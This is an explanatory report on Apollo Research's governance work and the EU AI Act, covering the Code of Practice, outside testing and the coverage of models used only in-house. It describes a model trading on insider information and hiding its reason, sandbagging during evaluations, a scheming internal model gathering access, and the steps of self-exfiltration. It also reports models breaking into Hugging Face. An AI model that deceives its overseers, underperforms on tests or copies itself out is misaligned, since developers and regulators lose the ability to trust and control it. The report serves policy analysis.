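# Apollo Research's governance team and the EU AI Act

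## The governance team and the European rules it works on

Apollo Research is a London-based organisation, founded in 2023, that tests advanced AI models for deception. It focuses mainly on scheming, which Apollo's *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts* defines as an AI system secretly and systematically pursuing objectives that its user or developer does not share. According to Apollo's *About Apollo*, OpenAI let Apollo examine its o1 model before releasing it in 2024, and Apollo ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025.

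Apollo also has a small governance team, which shares what the testers learn with governments and the European Union. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission describes the EU's AI Act as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. The Act has separate rules for the most capable models, the kind Apollo tests. The team gave input on the Code of Practice that fills in the details of those rules. It has also analysed whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house, and has pressed for outside testers to see more of a model than its answers.

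### What the team does, and who is on it

Much of the team's work is private. Apollo says it shows officials unpublished demonstrations, writes briefing papers, and gives spoken and written advice on request. One early demonstration, made for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, is public. Apollo set up a language model as a stock trader under pressure to perform, and the model acted on an insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Apollo Research (2024) reported in a review of its first year that decision-makers at the summit saw the demonstration.

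The team has published mostly policy papers. In one, it proposed that before releasing a model, developers tell selected government bodies about the model's "precursory capabilities", the smaller components from which a dangerous capability could later develop. In a follow-up, it proposed using the same components as tripwires in companies' own safety policies. In a third paper, it designed a system for reporting AI incidents, drawing on nuclear power, aviation and biosafety. The team did not write these papers specifically for the EU. Apollo lists its input to the EU Code alongside its input to several American bills, as two uses of the same research on evaluations.

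By the time of Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the team had settled on three areas: loss of control, internal deployment and automated AI research. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Internal deployment means making a model available only inside the company that developed it. Automated AI research is the newest area, and the team focuses especially on what Apollo calls "AI Handoff", the process by which people pass significant decision-making power to AI systems. Apollo expected this area to take up much of its attention for the rest of 2026.

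Charlotte Stix leads the team as Chief Governance Officer. She also led the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts. In November 2026 Apollo's staff page named two other governance staff, Matteo Pistillo and Alejandro Ortega. Pistillo is a lawyer who qualified in New York and the EU, and his research covers internal deployment, loss of control and evaluations, according to Lawfare's *Matteo Pistillo*. His legal background makes him the natural person for questions of EU law. Ortega trained in physics and philosophy and worked on nuclear regulation and voluntary safety standards before joining Apollo, according to SCAI's *Alejandro Ortega* (2025).

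### From non-profit to company

Apollo began as a non-profit under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives a younger project's donations and handles its legal and financial administration. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, an American form of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) said the main reason was that companies' growing demand for safety research and testing exceeded what it thought a non-profit could supply. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer and raised a first round of investment led by the firm 50Y.

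To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Apollo will reserve a second seat for a mission director if the board grows to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been an official adviser to Apollo since 2024.

The governance team still runs partly on philanthropic money, but the change affects how an official should read its advice. Apollo now sells a monitoring tool for AI agents, and it wrote of the safety market that "we actively intend to build out and shape this market". A rule requiring developers to use outside evaluators would bring customers to firms like Apollo. That commercial interest does not make the advice wrong, and Apollo was arguing for outside testing well before it had shareholders. Apollo had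 partly addressed the interest in November 2025 by publishing norms on conflicts of interest.

### The Act's rules for the most capable models

Most of the AI Act's rules depend on what a system is used for, so software that screens job applicants carries heavier duties than a spam filter. A general-purpose AI model fits this scheme badly because it can perform many tasks and other firms can build it into many products, including job screeners and spam filters. The Act therefore has separate rules for such models, with duties that fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model and puts it on the market. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply whether the provider is in the Union or a third country. American developers that offer their models in Europe are therefore covered, though lawyers can argue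 over whether the Act covers a model that never goes on sale.

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. Providers of models with *systemic risk* have further duties. The Act's definition ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It covers large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights, that can spread through the many products built on one model.

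Since capability is hard to measure directly, the Act uses computing power as a first test. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. If training a model took more than 10^25 of them in total (a one followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A common rule of thumb gives a feel for the number:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

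Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens requires about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data requires 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it. More than 30 models had passed the threshold by May 2026, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI, as reported by Tech Jacks Solutions.

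Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Better data can make a smaller model more capable, and a large training run can produce a less capable model than expected. So a provider whose model meets the compute threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Article 55 contains the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not mention scheming, Apollo's preferred word, but Apollo's specialism still falls within the subject of the law. One of the Act's recitals,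 the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, refers to unintended problems of control over models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission, when it announced the start of enforcement, counted loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

### How a voluntary Code relates to a binding law

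Article 55 is short and does not specify how thorough an evaluation has to be or whether an outsider must take part. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, supplies that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. It is a way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that decline can use other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Those companies must still meet the Act's duties, and they have to explain more to satisfy the Commission that their own approach is adequate. The Commission can also fine a company that has signed, but only for breaching the Act, so a broken promise under the Code matters legally as evidence about whether the company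 has met its duties.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused outright, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. For the chapter that matters to Apollo, then, the notable gaps at the start were Meta and the Chinese companies. (A figure of more than 180 signatories, which appeared in the press in the summer of 2026, belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

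### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The rules for general-purpose models began in stages, with a year between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
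| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

A week before the enforcement date, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe states explicitly in its summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

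The amendments did enlarge the job of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It alone now also supervises most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). So a company that builds a chatbot on its own model will usually answer to the AI Office for both. This makes the office an even more obvious place to go for an organisation that wants European rules to reflect its research on frontier models.

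Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has a modest staff for this work. Its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

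The Office also depends on others for information. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026) reported his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This dependence gives the Office reason to listen to outside specialists, but it doesn't show which ones the Office listens to.

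### Apollo's contacts with EU bodies

Apollo Research was already in contact with the AI Office in the Office's first months. In its May 2024 review, Apollo reported "active policy outreach" to the Office and planned to keep building the relationship. It also planned to contribute to the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that works on technical standards for AI. Apollo mentions that committee in neither its 2025 governance overview nor its May 2026 update, so it may have contributed little.

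In its 2025 overview, Apollo said it had met members of the AI Office. It also listed meetings with the American, British, Korean and French AI safety institutes, several US congressional offices and officers from American intelligence agencies. Its focus has since shifted further towards Washington. In a May 2026 update, Apollo announced an office there, citing significantly increased interest from the US government, but announced nothing similar for Brussels. The European item in that update was a chapter on how the AI Act covers internal deployment, written for a Cambridge legal commentary.

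All of this comes from Apollo. The accounts are plausible, since an AI Office with a safety unit would probably speak to one of the few organisations that specialise in testing for scheming. But "outreach" and "met" are vague. Apollo gives no dates for the meetings, names no officials and does not report what the Office asked for or did with the answers. Its input to the Code of Practice is easier to examine, because its proposals can be compared with a published EU text.

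## Apollo's input to the Code of Practice and what the Code requires

### The drafting process

Independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code over nine months. The AI Office chose them partly for their lack of financial interests. They worked in four groups, one on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and three on the rules for models with systemic risk. Of these three, Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake the group on how companies should organise themselves to manage risk.

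Hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups took part. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the chairs then put out three drafts for written comment. Comments were due on 28 November 2024 for the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), on 15 January 2025 for its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and on 30 March 2025 for its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first two drafts drew 354 and 336 responses. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Code was due in early May 2025 and came out about two months late.

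Apollo Research says its work on evaluations informed its input to the Code. That work covered the access evaluators need, the limits of evaluations, incentives for evaluators, and "safe harbours", which protect good-faith researchers from retaliation. Apollo does not appear to have published the input, and its account leaves out which drafts it commented on, what wording it proposed and whether it sat in a working group. Some participants disclosed more. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), for example, announced its comments on the third draft and named the three working groups it had joined. The best available guide to Apollo's input is what it published on the same subjects, starting with a 2024 statement of five policy positions.

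### Apollo's five positions

The first position in Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* is that evaluations alone cannot assure the safety of an AI system. One reason is deception by AI models, which is Apollo's specialism. A model that can deceive its testers can also hide unrelated abilities, for example by failing a hacking test on purpose. Apollo wanted "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that if one fails the others still hold. It also wanted independent checks on evaluation results, and tests based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

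Apollo also wanted developers to test models before, during and after training, and again before using them inside the company. It wanted developers to reassess the risk when a model's "available affordances" (its tools and permissions) change. For example, giving a model a web browser and a payment account changes the risk it poses.

Apollo also proposed linking test results to records of later incidents. If a model passes a test for a harmful behaviour and later shows that behaviour in use, the test was probably poor. Governments could use these records to drop ineffective tests or evaluators and to decide which research to fund.

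Fourth, Apollo described outside evaluation as a young field and wanted it to become a profession, with a code of conduct, shared methods, a network of selected evaluators and eventually certification. It also wanted a way to "evaluate the evaluators". Finally, it asked governments to monitor AI capabilities together, so that they could respond to a threat with measures such as cross-border licensing or treaties.

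### Precursory capabilities as warning signs

Apollo later developed the idea of monitoring in its papers on precursory capabilities. Suppose the danger is that a model copies itself to a server outside its developer's control. The model would have to find its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get past the access controls, obtain a server and start running there. Testers can check for each of these skills separately. A model with only two of the four cannot copy itself out, but its developer knows that it is closer to doing so than its predecessor was, and can tighten security before the other two appear.

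The approach has limits. Some components are ordinary skills that customers want, such as setting up a server, so an alarm based on them would go off often. A new model might also gain the missing skills all at once.

The final Code has a similar mechanism. Providers must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and run lighter tests at set points during development. A provider could define its tiers by precursory capabilities, but the Code does not require this.

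### Apollo's positions and the final text

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set the standard for tests in Appendix 3.1. Evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- *Internal validity* means that a result is accurate for the test setting, for instance because the sample was large enough and the model had not seen the questions in training.
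- *External validity* means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- *Reproducibility* means that other researchers can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

This is close to Apollo's call for repeatable and robust evaluations. External validity is the hardest part for the behaviour Apollo studies, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests. The Code suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real world, which lets readers see the differences but does not remove them.

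Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the technical work of drawing out everything a model can do. Providers must use techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and the Code's glossary counts a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing" as deception. Testers must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it will have in expected use. This appendix is the part of the Code closest to Apollo's specialism, but it doesn't name a method that would establish whether a model is sandbagging. It gives only general examples, such as more computing time, better tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task).

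Measure 4.1 partly matches Apollo's view that evaluations are not enough. It requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. For example, a provider might set a tier at the point where a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. If tests put the model just below that point, the provider has to consider that the testers may have missed something, or that better tools will make the model more capable after release. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and doesn't specify its size, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same test result.

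The Code also requires safeguards and monitoring after release, which fits with defence in depth. But its examples of evaluation methods do not include interpretability, which Apollo wanted as a basis for tests. The Code covers a model's whole life, as Apollo wanted, but ties the first full assessment to market release. Apollo also wanted a safety case before internal use.

The Code covers incidents in more detail than Apollo's 2024 statement. A provider has two days to make an initial report if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including one in which a model copies out its own weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, and must include a root cause analysis.

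Apollo Research designed its own proposed incident regime for the narrower purpose of letting governments track and quickly counter national security threats from AI systems. Both schemes bring incidents to a public authority's attention. The Code also makes a serious incident or a near miss a reason for the provider to revisit its risk assessment, which covers part of Apollo's idea of linking incidents to evaluations. The Code does not create a system for using incident records to compare evaluators or retire weak tests.

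The Code matches the last two positions least closely. It sets qualifications for evaluators but does not certify or supervise them. The second draft let the AI Office recognise assessors and promised a list of them. Appendix 3.5 of the final Code does neither, so the text moved away from Apollo's position on this point. The Code also cannot set up international monitoring, because it consists of companies' commitments to an EU regulator. At most, it gives the AI Office company forecasts and reports that the Office could discuss with other governments.

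### The clause on outside evaluators

The drafters changed the rule on outside testing before release in every version.

| Version | Comments due | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 28 November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent expert testing, with the circumstances left open |
| Second draft | 15 January 2025 | Only for risks where the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the market, or lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk itself |
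| Third draft | 30 March 2025 | For all identified systemic risks from 2 November 2025, unless the model is safely derived from, or at least as safe as, an earlier one |
| Final Code | None (published 10 July 2025) | Required, unless the model is similarly safe or the provider cannot appoint a qualified evaluator |

In the first draft, the European Commission asked when external testing was appropriate and how to allow for the "current immaturity of the industry". The second draft required it only in certain cases. The third made it the default, and the final Code kept that rule. Appendix 3.5 requires providers to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the providers' own evaluations, with two exemptions.

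The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference may materially raise the risk. Minor updates will often qualify, but a new flagship model that clearly beats its predecessors on those benchmarks should not. One weakness is that any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, even if no outsider has ever tested it, provided that the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

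The second exemption applies when a provider fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then count the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office.

How often companies use this exemption will depend on the supply of evaluators. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have duties for systemic risk. But in their statement on the final text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2025), they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the number of evaluators does not keep up, more companies could truthfully report that they found none. Whether the clause works therefore depends partly on building up the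 profession, as Apollo proposed.

The Code requires providers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless the similar-safety exemption applies. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Apollo had studied this kind of safe harbour. It was much less controversial than testing before release, and the European Commission recorded that few respondents had objected to it in the first draft.

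### Agreement is not evidence of influence

The Code and Apollo's positions overlap on rigour, deception in tests, incident reporting and outside evaluators, but this does not show that Apollo influenced the Code. Article 55 of the Act already requires incident reporting, so the Code had to cover it regardless. Outside testing was in the first draft, before anyone had commented on a text, and the drafters reported that several groups then pushed to make it stricter. Apollo was also one of hundreds of contributors, many of whom had read the same research.

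Showing that Apollo influenced the Code would take more specific evidence. Good signs would be distinctive wording from an Apollo submission that first appeared in a later draft, or a drafter's statement that Apollo had changed a clause. Without Apollo's submission, nobody outside the process can compare the wording. Apollo may have influenced the text, particularly on sandbagging, where its expertise is unusual, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Apollo says only that its research informed its input, and makes no claim about what the drafters did with it.

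### The dispute over mandatory outside testing

Model providers raised the main objection, which the European Commission summarised in the second draft without naming any company. They argued that a strict duty went beyond existing practice because outside assessment was still such a new field. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company could not release a model until an outsider had agreed, and said that some of the testing would be unnecessary and onerous. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper from early 2025 in the German Bundestag's lobby register, criticised the draft more broadly, warning of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

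The fear of pre-approval looks weak against the final text, because evaluators have no veto. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it only has to submit its report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The exemption for similar models addresses much of the complaint about needless testing. The objection that the field is young is stronger, and the drafters conceded it with the second exemption. It is less convincing as an argument against having any duty, because leading developers were already using outside testers voluntarily, as OpenAI did with Apollo for o1, and a young profession needs steady demand to grow.

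Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition whose members include large technology companies, argues for the clause in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It says that outside assessment brings in a wider range of expertise than one company has, and gives the public more reason to trust that the results are objective. Trust is a particular problem when a company tests its own product, because the company loses money if a bad result delays a release. An outside evaluator has less to lose from that delay, though it may still want more work from the company.

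The clause has also been used to assess companies that never signed the Code. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared it with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

### Apollo's commercial interest

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) addresses whether a client could buy a favourable result, but not the company's own interest in mandatory outside testing. Apollo generally asks for payment at fair market value and refuses work in which its pay depends on the outcome. It does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation.

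These rules are sensible, and the ban on outcome-based pay removes the most obvious incentive to please a client. But the published rules leave some gaps. They set no limit on how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer. They bar investment from the developers Apollo evaluates, but do not mention investors who also own shares in those developers. This omission became more relevant when Apollo took outside investment in 2026. The rules also do not mention product sales, though a developer could buy both an evaluation and Watcher, Apollo's monitoring tool. Apollo published only some details of its policy, so unpublished rules may cover these cases.

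The gaps also matter under the Code. Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider, and require suitable conflict-of-interest policies. An ordinary fee for one evaluation probably does not amount to financial dependence, or hardly any commercial evaluator would qualify. Getting half of its revenue from one developer probably would make an evaluator dependent. The Code does not set a threshold, so the AI Office will have to decide what counts as dependence.

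A conflict-of-interest policy for individual evaluations cannot remove Apollo's interest in a larger market for evaluations. Apollo published its policy four months after the final Code, so the policy doesn't show what rules Apollo followed while giving its input. Apollo's support for certification and for oversight of evaluators counts somewhat in its favour, because both would expose its own work to scrutiny. But certification can also protect established firms by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. An official weighing Apollo's advice would do well to ask people who do not sell evaluations about the same questions, and to look closely at any proposed qualification that only a few existing firms could meet.

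## Whether the Act covers models used only inside the company

An AI company's engineers can use a new model for months before customers see it, and the company may decide never to sell it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would keep more and more of their most capable systems in-house, because AI research is among the most valuable work those systems can do. A company whose models speed up its research gets a better model sooner, which speeds up the research again. The leading company then has less reason to sell access to its best system.

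One example in Apollo's April 2025 report was Google, which had used AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. Nine months later, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cited about 90% for Anthropic, from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The companies may count differently, and writing code is only part of research, but in-house use had clearly become routine.

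In-house models also tend to have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that they may let an internal system edit their code or start training runs. Regulators get no user complaints or independent tests to warn them of problems.

Stix and colleagues described two dangers. In the first, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model in its research pipeline, perhaps in place of its safety researchers. The model gains access and computing resources through this role while hiding its aims. In the second, rapid progress in secret gives a company enough unchecked power to disrupt democratic institutions. Both dangers are hypothetical, and Apollo acknowledged that there is little public information about how companies use their models in-house.

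Apollo recommended that companies test for scheming before using a model internally, restrict who may use it and for what, and create two internal bodies to supervise these decisions. It also recommended that they tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do and prepare emergency plans with governments.

The team also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public release. The review did not settle what the AI Act in particular requires. Matteo Pistillo, the team's lawyer, addressed that question in a December 2025 memorandum, which he revised in January 2026.

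### What the Code asks about in-house use

Two measures in the Code of Practice touch on in-house use. Measure 7.1 requires a company's report to the AI Office on a model to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 requires the company to outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

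But the Code cannot extend the Act, so its measures apply only to models that the Act already covers. The company must submit the report when it places a model on the market. If it plans to release a model, it must also manage the model's risks during development. Whether the Act covers internal use therefore matters most for models that the company never releases.

### Four routes into the Act

The Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Article 2(1) covers providers that place a system on the market or put it into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, therefore starts with systems and finds four ways the Act could cover a system that never leaves the company.

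| Provision | What the company does | Link to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a), "putting into service" | Makes the system available for its own use | The use is in the Union |
| Article 2(1)(a), "placing on the market" | Makes the system available for use in its own business | The use is on the Union market |
| Article 2(1)(b) | Uses the system as a "deployer" | The deployer is established or located in the Union |
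| Article 2(1)(c) | Develops or uses the system outside the EU | Someone uses the output in the Union |

The argument from "putting into service" rests on the Act's definition of that term, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its Dublin staff an in-house coding agent seems to do that. The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are customers or employees.

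Pistillo has doubts about whether internal use counts as "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making something available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. A 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. By that logic, an in-house tool could be "on the market" although nobody can buy it. Pistillo concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also leave very little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, and lawmakers presumably intended the two terms to have different meanings.

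Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers, is simpler, because a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. A European office that uses its American parent's internal agent fits that description. But the Article 55 duties on systemic risk fall on model providers, not deployers.

Article 2(1)(c) extends furthest. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used inside it, even if the system doesn't run there or have users there. The Act counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as output.

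### From the system to the model

Even if this argument is right, a company can object that it applies only to AI systems, while the duties that matter most to Apollo apply to general-purpose models. The Act covers those models once they are on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then.

Pistillo's reply relies on Recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Companies rarely use a bare model for serious work. An agent that automates research needs access to code, computing power and data, and connecting a model to these makes it part of a system. So the model would come under the Act along with the system.

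He also argues from the Act's purpose. Without this reading, the Act would cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones, which would be odd for a law with special rules on systemic risk.

However, Recital 97 also contains an exception. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but does not answer it, which is the largest gap in the memorandum.

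Law firms give the exception more weight. Weil answers "Generally, no" when asking whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model used only internally, as long as the recital's two conditions hold. It bases this partly on the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which Paul Weiss, another law firm, describes as non-binding. Freshfields notes that the guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, and Pistillo cites that example to support his view. On Weil's reading, though, the example can cover only internal use that fails one of the conditions, so it supports his view less than he suggests.

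Recital 97 also contains a better answer for Apollo, which Pistillo does not use. Directly after the exception for internal processes, it provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk should *always* be subject to the relevant obligations. This may mean that the exception does not cover the most capable models. A company could reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply to a model on the market. Both sides also rely on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo makes the same point about a recital on research, which would widen an exception he wants to keep narrow.

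### The exceptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". If improving AI counts as science, this could exempt the use that worries Apollo. Pistillo argues that it mostly does not count, because a recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and only scientific research gets this exemption.

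The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves a production process, and can run at full industrial scale. He takes two tests from this, scale and purpose.

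Applied to AI, the tests would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, and probably also a model built for research on how neural networks compute. The Act would still cover an agent that makes the company's training chips run more efficiently, because the agent's purpose is to improve a product.

The comparison works better for purpose than for scale. Pistillo notes that plenty of pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. A recital in the EU's data protection law also weighs against the comparison, because it interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose can also be hard to judge, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. Pistillo leaves open what happens when a company puts an ordinary general-purpose model into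 a system built purely for science.

Even if the analogy is weak, the word "sole" in the exemption strongly supports his argument. A company that uses one agent both to study AI and to build its next commercial model has two purposes, so it would struggle to claim the exemption.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is put into service or placed on the market. On Pistillo's reading, if internal use counts as putting a system into service, the exclusion ends when internal use begins. He does not settle which earlier activities it covers. An earlier version of Apollo Research's summary placed all training outside the Act. The current version, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), leaves this undecided and also calls the main question of scope open.

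### A worked example

Suppose a developer in San Francisco builds a research agent on its newest general-purpose model and sells neither. The model is well above the Act's computing threshold. The agent designs experiments for the company's next commercial model, runs them in California and writes up the results. Engineers in the Paris office use those results to adjust that model's training.

The agent's output is used in the Union, so Article 2(1)(c) brings the agent into scope. Pistillo gives almost the same example. The scientific exemption does not apply, because the agent is used to improve a product. The exclusion for research before a system is put into service does not apply either, because the agent is already in use, even though the next model is still in development.

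The Act applies less clearly to the underlying model. Article 2(1)(c) mentions only systems, and Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market only if the system is on the market or in service. The Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use *in the Union*, and the Paris engineers read the agent's reports without operating it. The Act might therefore cover the agent but not the model, in which case the company would not have the Article 55 duties. It would have few duties for the agent, since the Act imposes its heavy duties on systems only for sensitive uses such as recruitment. Pistillo does not discuss this possibility.

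If the company gives the Paris engineers a login, the agent is in service in the Union. Under Recital 97, the Act then also covers the model, unless the exception for internal processes applies. The company would argue that the agent is not essential to any product, because its engineers could do the same work. That argument becomes less convincing as the agent does more of the research.

If this is right, the duties could depend on whether a single European office has access to the agent, and a company could avoid them by denying its European staff access. Weil already advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to take a similar step with customers, by excluding use in the EU in their contracts.

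### Later analysis and California's law

Kwon and Casper read the Act much as Pistillo does, but their argument follows his so closely through the same articles that their agreement adds little independent support. They are more useful on what happens after scope is settled. The Code requires a provider to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, and the provider judges what is material. An in-house system may change every day through further training and new tools. Each change can look minor even when the total is large, and the AI Office may not know that the system exists.

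California avoided the argument over scope by naming internal use in its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Large developers must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house. Every three months, they must send the authorities a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

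This is clearer than the AI Act, but it also has gaps. Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively", so a company can argue about when experiments become regulated use. The authorities receive summaries without the underlying test data, and the law provides no independent check. A company must publish transparency reports only when it makes a model available to others. The duties in Europe's Code are more detailed, but they may not apply to an in-house model at all.

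### The 2026 incidents and the Commission's response

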